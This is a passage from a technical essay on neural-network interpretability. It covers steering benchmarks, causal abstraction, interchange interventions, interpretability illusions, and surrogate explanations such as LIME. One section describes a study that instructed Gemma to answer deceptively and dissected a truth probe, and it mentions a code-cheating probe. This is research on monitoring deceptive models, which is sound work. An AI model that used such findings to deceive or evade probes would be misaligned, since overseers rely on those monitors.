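*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on both detecting concepts and steering. It used two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each layer studied and 144 labelled examples per concept. For detection, a method had to recognise whether a text contained the concept, including in hard cases where a related word appeared in another sense. For steering, another language model gave the altered output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that included the concept still scored 0 if it ignored the instruction.

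The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, even though $N^{-1}a$ should be best according to the derivation. This is probably because of Shmueli's point about small samples. Using the difference of means as a read-out assumes that the noise is equal in every neuron and uncorrelated between neurons. That assumption is false, but it means the researcher doesn't have to estimate $N$, which has about 4.5 million separate entries for a layer of 3,000 numbers. $N^{-1}a$ is also best in theory only if the test texts have the same kind of noise as the training texts, and the hard cases appeared only in the test texts.

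For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Among the methods that alter activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was competitive with these. It learns a single direction and trains it to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. It did well on both tasks, which suggests that a compromise between the best direction for detecting and the best direction for steering may reduce performance only slightly in practice.

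Sparse autoencoders did badly on both tests. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and a separate dictionary direction for writing it back into the activation, so it does not have to compromise between the two. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason to treat the dictionary direction as the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled forum posts to match features to topics, and tuned the steering strength for each match. Steering then worked almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but still not as well as prompting. Much of the earlier failure at steering therefore came from how researchers had chosen and labelled the features.

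### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a truth probe's direction affect a network's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to break down the activations at one layer. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and dictionary direction $d_i$, the output of a probe with weights $w$ is approximately

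$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how well each one lines up with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in each one affected the network's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

Then they removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped:

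| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output, counting strength | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The network always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from garbled output. The size of the change does not explain them either, because removing the best-aligned features took away more than twice as much of the activation as removing the features high on both lists (13.9% vs. 5.7%).

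Tiwari and colleagues emphasise that features can move the probe without moving the network, and this is true of the features best aligned with the probe. But the set of features that moved the network most also moved the probe most. They chose that set using only the probe and the features' strengths, without looking at how the network's output responded. Its effect nearly matched that of deleting the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. Ranking features by alignment ignores how active each one is, and a feature that lines up perfectly with the probe contributes nothing when it is off.

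This differs from the gap between read-out and signal, because Tiwari and colleagues found the probe's direction by predicting activations from the truth of the statements, so it was already a signal direction. They rejected a logistic-regression probe because its most important features depended on how strongly its weights were penalized. Across the penalty settings they tried, the logistic-regression probe's accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the overlap between its 30 most important features and those of the unpenalized version fell as low as 7%.

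The features high on both lists push the network towards answering "True". In a run on 800 statements, removing all 16 of them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This did not make the network honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. When the researchers chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, removing features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number that only the probe ranked highly flipped 8.5%. This gap was narrower than in the main test. The main results come from one layer of one model. The researchers tried a second probe, for detecting cheating in computer code, but the sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of its signal, so removing features could not show what that probe relied on.

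### How to correct it

The best read-out and the signal direction conflict only when a method uses one vector both to classify and to intervene. A researcher can compute both directions from the same labelled activations, then classify with the read-out and intervene with the signal direction. Marks and Tegmark do almost exactly this. They multiply their difference of means by $\Sigma^{-1}$ when they classify statements like those in the training data, and use the difference of means alone when they intervene.

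The correction relies on the property having a linear signal. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and replaced its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Neither a linear read-out nor its corrected version would explain much about a network like that.

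Correlated variables are a more common problem. If the heartbeat sped up whenever the brain signal appeared, the corrected direction would include the heartbeat. To separate the two, the researcher would have to find data in which they vary independently, or change one without changing the other. Researchers can instead learn the direction from interventions, by searching for the direction that, when altered, changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

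## Whether causal analysis singles out one explanation

If a researcher finds a direction that behaves like a variable in a proposed algorithm when they intervene on it, they have a causal account that predicts the effects of interventions. But another researcher might get equally good results with a different algorithm, and then neither result would show how the network works.

### Swapping activations between runs

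The basic tool is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activation on one input with the value it had on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes sentences about the locations of landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation replacing that component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

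This does not show whether the component holds the name of the landmark or the name of the city, since either would produce "Paris". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* proposes a more specific test. The researcher writes down an algorithm, pairs each of its variables with a location in the network, and checks whether a swap at that location changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable changes the algorithm's output. If the outputs match for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that interventions on the algorithm's variables correspond to interventions on the network.

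Suppose a network adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $S = x + y$, stores $S$ at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, the researcher needs a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6).

In the algorithm, $S$ is 9 on the source. Running the algorithm on the base with $S$ set to 9 gives $9 + 3 = 12$ instead of the usual 6. In the network, the researcher records the activation at $L$ on the source, then runs the network on the base with the recorded activation replacing the one at $L$. If the network outputs 12, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

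An output of 12 would rule out both that $L$ has no effect, which would give 6, and that $L$ holds the whole sum, which would give 15. But it would not show that $L$ holds $x + y$. The output would also be 12 if $L$ held $y + z$ ($1 + 5 + 6$) or $x + z$ ($4 + 2 + 6$). All three hypotheses predict 12 because each digit in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. The source (4, 7, 9) would distinguish them, because they would then predict 14, 17 and 15 respectively.

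There are a thousand possible inputs to this network and so a million pairs of base and source. For larger networks, researchers sample pairs $(b_i, s_i)$ and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,N_{L\leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = C_{S\leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\big].$$

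Here $N$ is the network, $C$ is the algorithm, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. This is the accuracy $A(E)$ defined earlier, with the interventions limited to swaps.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applies the method to two networks that classify how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. A program built the sentences by combining words and phrases according to logical rules, so those rules were a natural algorithm to test. A network built on BERT classified 88% of the pairs correctly, and its internals partly matched the algorithm. A simpler network got 46% right, and its internals showed no such structure.

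### Learning where a variable sits

Swapping stored numbers isolates a variable only if that variable has stored numbers to itself. The mixed-up version of the two-bit network stores $(a+b,\ a-b)$ and outputs the average, which is $a$. A base with $a=0$ and $b=1$ is stored as $(1,-1)$, and a source with $a=1$ and $b=0$ is stored as $(1,1)$. The first number is 1 in both, so swapping it changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only this swap would wrongly conclude that the first number plays no part in storing $a$.

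The swap has to go along a direction instead. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

With $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the new activation is $(2, 0)$, which the network stores when both bits are 1. So $a$ has changed, $b$ has not, and the output is correctly 1.

In a real network, nobody knows $v$ beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it. The method starts from an arbitrary direction, makes many swaps, and adjusts the direction so that the network's outputs better match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. With several variables, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation and assigns each variable some of the rotated coordinates.

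*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where the rotation was essential. The task shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are matched or both are mismatched. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. In a small network trained on the task, researchers could not find sets of neurons that held these intermediate answers, but the algorithm fitted the network after a rotation.

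### How any algorithm can fit

The search has learned parameters of its own, so it raises the same worry as a powerful probe. The map between network and algorithm might perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The plain two-bit network stores $(a, b)$ and outputs $a$. On a rival account, it works out whether the bits differ and then uses $b$ to recover $a$. That is, it computes $d = a \oplus b$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and then outputs $d \oplus b$. This algorithm's outputs are always right, because $(a \oplus b) \oplus b = a$. But it looks absurd as a description of the network, which multiplies $b$ by zero and never compares the bits.

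Now let the researcher describe activations through the map

$$\varphi(h_1, h_2) = (h_1 \oplus h_2,\ h_2),$$

which turns $(a, b)$ into $(d, b)$ and is easy to reverse. To swap $d$, the researcher translates the base activation into $(d, b)$, puts in the source's $d$, translates back, and lets the network finish. With base $(0,0)$ and source $(1,0)$, $d$ changes from 0 to 1, the translation back gives $(1,0)$, and the network outputs 1. The rival algorithm also gives $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. The two agree on all 16 pairs of base and source, and they agree when the researcher swaps $b$ instead, so the rival account has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. If the researcher could swap only along a single direction, the rival account would fail on at least one pair, whichever direction that was.

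Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen very widely. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network, so that each variable can have a neuron to itself in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
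5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network if the map can be any reversible function. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain other swaps.

The proof uses the second assumption to show that each activation comes from only one input. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and put each variable in its own slot and everything else in the spare slots. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered list back into an activation. The third assumption guarantees that some activation leads to whatever output the algorithm now gives, so the map can return that activation. The map then computes the algorithm itself, and the later layers only turn the result into the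 output.

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection to the claim that the mind is a computer. They argued that if any matching of physical states to computational states will do, almost anything implements almost any computation. Other philosophers replied that the matching must also hold for causes and for what would have happened otherwise. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the new theorem is stronger than the old argument, because the same conclusion follows even when the matching meets those requirements.

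### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. They compared maps that use individual neurons, maps that allow a rotation, and maps that are themselves neural networks and can be run backwards.

The first experiment used the matching-pairs task and a network of three layers with 16 units each. With rotations, the obvious algorithm fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which seems to show where the network keeps the intermediate answers. With the neural-network map, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so that difference disappeared. The most complex map still scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

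The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object unchanged and does everything else in the final step. It scored about 50%, no better than guessing, under all three kinds of map. When the researchers trained the neural-network map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them, but on 1.28 million swaps it never got above 55%. They infer that their map was too small to represent the very complicated function in the proof. So the fit that the theorem guarantees for any algorithm can be hard to find in practice, even in a tiny network.

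Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm finds which name is repeated and answers with the other. Only the two larger models learn this task, but with the neural-network map, the algorithm fitted all four perfectly when their weights were still random.

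This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model cannot solve it, and only the map was trained.

Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their score stayed low early in training and rose with the model's ability, nearing perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that rotations measure something real and the complex maps do not, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but allowing every map makes the test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers faced the same choice over the complexity of probes and never settled on one rule.

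An experiment in the appendix to Sutter and colleagues' paper does more to resolve this than the main results. In the original tests, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same names did. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find any map that worked on the untrained model with 410 million weights, so the earlier perfect fit had evidently relied on particular names. On the trained model, the neural-network map was still perfect and the rotation still scored fairly high.

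Testing with new names therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, at least on this task. But Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on the language models, so it is not yet known whether the test can also distinguish between algorithms. Another algorithm that solves the task might have passed the same test.

### Many directions with the same effect

Limiting the map to a single direction doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Makelov and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that copies its input. It stores $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs

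$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The signal travels through the third unit. The first unit holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is 0 on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves the third unit alone, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the swap carries that difference into the second unit, which passes it to the output. The score is perfect for every pair of inputs, but through a route that the network never uses by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

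These are only two of the possibilities. Swapping from $x'$ into $x$ along any direction $v = (v_1, v_2, v_3)$ of length 1 gives

$$y = x + (x' - x)(v_1 + v_3)(2v_2 + v_3),$$

which equals $x'$ whenever $(v_1 + v_3)(2v_2 + v_3) = 1$. Infinitely many directions satisfy this, so even in a network with three hidden units, swaps cannot show which direction carries the signal. Non-uniqueness can also affect the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that many algorithms can fit one network, and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it.

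Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using the same kind of sentence about two people and a gift. Earlier research had found that some of the model's attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. An MLP layer between them, a block of units that processes each position in the text separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing to the task.

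They ran distributed alignment search both inside this MLP layer and in the residual stream, the shared channel that all the components write to. They then tried to remove any illusion. Part of a direction inside the MLP layer may have no effect on the layer's output, because the next weights multiply it by zero. This is true of at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the layer. If the effect of a swap disappears when this disconnected part is removed, then that part caused the effect.

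| What they swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the right name (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

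The model's preference is the difference between its scores for the two names, so a fall of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average. In the MLP layer, swapping one direction had a considerable effect, even though swapping the whole layer had none. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, whereas the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same change.

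Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* argues that the search failed in the MLP layer, because it flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets more than 90% right. The fall in preference makes this result look better than it is. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log odds still leaves odds of more than 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

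Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusions, claiming that even the third unit fails it in the three-unit network. After removing the disconnected part of that direction, they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining vector to length 1, which a swap along a direction requires. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The suspicious direction also passes, because the network has only one output, and removing the disconnected part and rescaling turns both directions into $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$. The test therefore cannot tell good directions from bad ones in this network, which makes the network a poor example for either side. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two directions.

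The two groups agree about nearly everything in the GPT-2 results except what to call them. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Their strongest criticism concerns another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction learned this way fits a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and probably does nothing for other facts. But a high score on new inputs would not be enough either, because in the three-unit network the unused route works for every input. A researcher can guard against this by also swapping the whole component. If that changes nothing, a large effect from one direction inside it is suspicious.

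### Backup components and misplaced edits

Swaps can also miss variables that a network uses. One reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has disabled. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of self-repair in large language models from McGrath and colleagues (2023) and warn that backup components might also respond to swaps. A correct hypothesis could then get a low interchange intervention accuracy.

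Researchers have run into a similar difficulty when editing facts in language models. Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to find where models store facts, then changed individual facts by slightly altering the weights of one layer. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits can also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored, which one would not expect if patching had located the fact.

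Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that a swap along one direction has a close equivalent among edits to the weights. Let $W$ be the weights that turn an MLP layer's activation $h$ into its output $Wh$. A swap along $v$ changes the output to $Wh + c\,Wv$, where $c$ is the difference between source and base along $v$. Now leave the activation alone and change the weights to

$$W' = W + \frac{c\,(Wv)\,h^\top}{\|h\|^2}.$$

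Since $h^\top h = \|h\|^2$, the edited layer outputs $W'h = Wh + c\,Wv$, the same as the original layer after the swap. So wherever a swap can change the model's answer through a dormant route, an edit can too, whether or not the layer stored the fact before.

This may not matter to an engineer who only wants the model to give a different answer. But Makelov and colleagues also point to studies in which edits often failed to carry over to logically related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend French lessons to people planning to visit it. The edit would then have changed one answer without changing whatever the model uses to produce the others.

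### Simple maps and new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, and are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, but they argue that not every such claim is an explanation. People almost always want to know how a network will behave on new inputs or after more training, and an algorithm is a good explanation if it helps them predict that behaviour.

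In the matching-pairs task, someone might train a network on shapes and faces and then show it arrows. If the network's processing turns "two arrows pointing the same way" into the internal state it already uses for "same", the obvious algorithm will predict its answer. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because the network doesn't compute with the variables the map constructs. The failure on new names in the untrained Pythia model fits this argument well. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helps predict how a model will handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

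The argument doesn't work when there are no new inputs. The two-bit network has only four, and the rival account with $d = a \oplus b$ is right about all of them. It is also right about the intervention that flips the second stored number. Under the rival account, this flips both $d$ and $b$, so $d \oplus b$ stays the same, and so does the network's output. No experiment within these four states can tell the two accounts apart. A researcher could instead set the first stored number to 7, which no input produces. The network then outputs 7, as "output the first stored number" predicts, while the rival's map does not cover an activation of 7. The theorem covers only values that real inputs can produce, so testing unusual values is one way to avoid it, though they are weaker evidence about how the network normally behaves.

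The other way to choose between the accounts is by simplicity. The rival account needs an extra comparison in the algorithm and a map that undoes it, and neither helps to predict anything. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps, but the simplest useful map may not always be linear. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols nonlinearly, with the direction of a vector giving the symbol and its size giving the position. They knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, though some features need more than one dimension. Linear maps therefore seem a sensible place to start with language models, but a failed search may mean only that the variable is stored in another form.

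Researchers can also make the test stricter. Wu and colleagues insist on learning a direction from many examples and testing it on others. They report scores of around 85% for Alpaca, a language model, on a reasoning task whose test inputs differed substantially from the training inputs. But an average score doesn't show how a hypothesis's errors are distributed across inputs. If a hypothesis is exactly right for 90% of inputs, and a swap fails whenever the base or the source is one of the other 10%, the score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. A hypothesis that is slightly wrong on every input could get the same score.

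*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to tell these cases apart by grouping inputs according to whether they can stand in for each other in swaps, then training a classifier to predict a new input's group. A researcher can then say where the algorithm holds and use the failures to revise it. The remaining disagreements may matter less if they concern only location. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) puts alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class. The infinitely many directions in the three-unit network would then count as a single explanation, "copy the input". That is enough to know what the network computes, but an engineer who wants to cut the connection that carries the signal still has to find the third unit.

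## How faithfully a simpler stand-in can copy a network

An algorithm that matches a network on only 90% of inputs may still be useful to someone who knows which 90%. Many researchers build a stand-in much simpler than the network, accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and try to avoid errors in the cases that matter to them. How well this works depends on what they build the stand-in to copy and which inputs they test it on.

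### A linear copy of a product

LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses close to one decision, copies only outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define it as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. LIME makes many altered versions $z$ of an input and runs the network $f$ on each. From a family of simple models, it then picks the stand-in $g$ with the lowest total cost:

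$$\text{cost}(g) = \sum_{z} k(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z)\big]^2 + C(g).$$

The weight $k(z)$ is largest for versions close to the original input, so the sum measures local error. The penalty $C(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for example by counting its nonzero weights.

Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, $f = x_1 x_2$, and someone wants a linear account of its output at $(1, 1)$. The best one is $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and its error is

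$$x_1 x_2 - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1).$$

At $(1.1, 1.1)$ the stand-in gives 1.2 and the network 1.21. At $(-1, -1)$ the stand-in gives $-3$ and the network 1.

A common score for a copy like this is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around 1 with standard deviation $s$, the score is $2/(2+s^2)$:

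| Spread of each input around 1 | Typical error | Fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

The network and the stand-in are the same in every row, and only the region changes.

Around $(-1,-1)$ the best linear account is $-x_1 - x_2 - 1$. Raising $x_1$ lowers the output here, whereas it raised the output in the earlier region. Each account is right in its own region, but linear formulas make this easy to forget. One reason people find linear models easy to grasp, according to Räz (2022) in *ML Interpretability*, is that the same change in an input changes the output by the same amount everywhere, which is true of no other kind of model. A reader who sees $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ will naturally assume that the network behaves this way everywhere too. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter near one input but not in general,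 or in general but not near that input.

LIME usually removes words from a text or greys out patches of an image instead of adjusting numbers, and the same problem arises there. Imagine a spam filter that outputs 1 only if a message contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. If LIME gave equal weight to the four versions of the message with and without each word, the best linear stand-in would be

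$$\tfrac12(\text{free}) + \tfrac12(\text{prize}) - \tfrac14.$$

The stand-in gives the full message 0.75 and a message with only one of the words 0.25. These scores suggest that each word counts as evidence by itself, but the filter ignores either word alone. Stand-ins like this can't capture some other behaviour at all. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which nobody could discover by covering up parts of a photograph.

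A rough stand-in can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME's approximation of the classifier showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection, so the classifier's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem. The approximation only had to be accurate enough to show that the classifier relied on a word that should not have mattered.

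### Whether an explanation must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations that rely on a stand-in "must be wrong", because a completely faithful stand-in would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. Similarly, by Rao's theorem, a simpler function must differ from the original somewhere.

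A simple stand-in can be exact. "Output $a$" is exact for the two-bit network and much shorter than a list of its weights. Rudin allows for such cases, but says that the original model was then interpretable all along. Her argument shows only that a simple stand-in either makes mistakes or is something people could have used in place of the network.

She adds that a stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. Agreement of 90% can be even less reassuring than she suggests. If a network approves nine loans out of ten, a stand-in that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time but cannot explain any of the network's refusals. However, LIME can estimate its fidelity around each decision and show users the estimate, which partly addresses the concern that they cannot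 tell where the errors are.

Rudin's more important objection is that a stand-in may match a model's outputs while using different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.

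Suppose risk scores fall steeply with age among the young and hardly at all among the old. A straight line cannot follow that curve, so it leaves errors that depend on age. If one racial group is younger on average, a linear stand-in can reduce those errors by giving weight to race. It then predicts the scores better than it would without race, but misrepresents how they are calculated. Someone with access to COMPAS could find out whether it uses race by changing only the race in a person's record and checking whether the score changes, but the model's owner keeps it secret.

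Rudin recommends abandoning stand-ins for models that people can read directly. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

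These are strong examples, but they come from data whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of past arrests. Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and that an interpretable model is harder to define there. Language doesn't come with such columns either. So her evidence against a trade-off doesn't yet cover the networks whose internals are hardest to explain.

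### When a falsehood does no harm

Some philosophers accept that stand-ins are false but deny that this is a fault. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shares Chirimuuta's view that understanding does not need a true explanation. A subway map deliberately gets distances and tunnels wrong, which helps passengers understand the subway, but it still has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez therefore asks that a stand-in be accurate enough for its purpose, come with clear information about where it fails, and take a form that its intended users can follow. The balance between accuracy and ease of understanding will differ between a doctor and an engineer.

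Part of his case is that we have no alternative with deep networks, since nobody can trace a decision to particular causal paths through the hidden layers. That claim has become less convincing because researchers have since traced some of these paths, including the attention heads in GPT-2 that detect a repeated name. The comparison with maps doesn't depend on it, though, because passengers would still want a subway map even if they could get a perfect survey of the tunnels.

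Páez gives no general way to tell a harmless distortion from a harmful one. Sullivan (2024) tries to provide one in *SIDEs*, starting with two models that make false assumptions. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplified the calculation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

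Sullivan borrows a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which a good idealisation distorts only things that make no difference to the result. In the product example, the linear stand-in leaves out $(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$. Near $(1, 1)$ this term is about 0.01, and leaving it out helps a reader see what matters. At $(-1, -1)$ it is 4, and without it the answer has the wrong sign. The omission is therefore a good idealisation for some inputs but not others, much as the ideal gas law fails at high pressure.

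Applying this test, Sullivan concludes that leading methods of ranking features by importance can fail, as can methods that look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. She discusses Fleisher's opposing view that feature-importance methods are good idealisations because they simplify, pick out what makes a difference and focus on one causal pattern. But other researchers have made LIME and a related method, SHAP, hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier, which the stand-in should have preserved. Fleisher therefore seems right about what these methods can do when they work, but Sullivan is right that users need evidence that the method has worked on the particular decision they want explained.

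This test also explains why Rudin's objection about race is more serious than her objection about the missing 10%. A stand-in may make many small errors and still identify what affects the original model's scores, but if it uses race and the model doesn't, it is wrong about what affects them even when it reproduces nearly every score.

Scientists who explain a network to learn about the world face a different problem. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that a reliable network and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify a claim about the phenomenon being studied. They can suggest a hypothesis, but it needs outside support. In the newsgroup example, a faithful explanation would show that the classifier relies on "Posting", but we would learn nothing about atheism from that.

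### Copying the activations

A stand-in can match a network's outputs for the wrong reasons, so some researchers copy the network's activations instead. A sparse autoencoder does this, but its sparsity penalty (of strength $\lambda$) reduces accuracy somewhat by design.

In the simplest case, an activation consists of a single dictionary direction with strength $c$. The best coefficient $z$ minimises $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed at 1.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 is set to zero.

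*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several designs that avoid the shrinkage. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of coefficients for each activation, so it doesn't need to penalise their size. But limiting the number of features also introduces error. If an activation contains four equally strong features at right angles to each other and the autoencoder can use only three of them, it loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. The autoencoder can avoid this loss only by adding directions for combinations of features, like the entry for "both bits are on" in the mixed-up two-bit network, and the network may not compute with those combinations.

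The training objective can even prefer the wrong dictionary when both candidates reconstruct perfectly. The mixed-up network stores $(a+b,\ a-b)$. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ correspond to $a$ and $b$, while $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ correspond to the sum and the difference. Either pair can rebuild all four activations exactly, if coefficients may be negative. Scaling every direction to length 1, the average sum of the coefficients' sizes is:

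| Dictionary | Bits independent | Bits agree on 80% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
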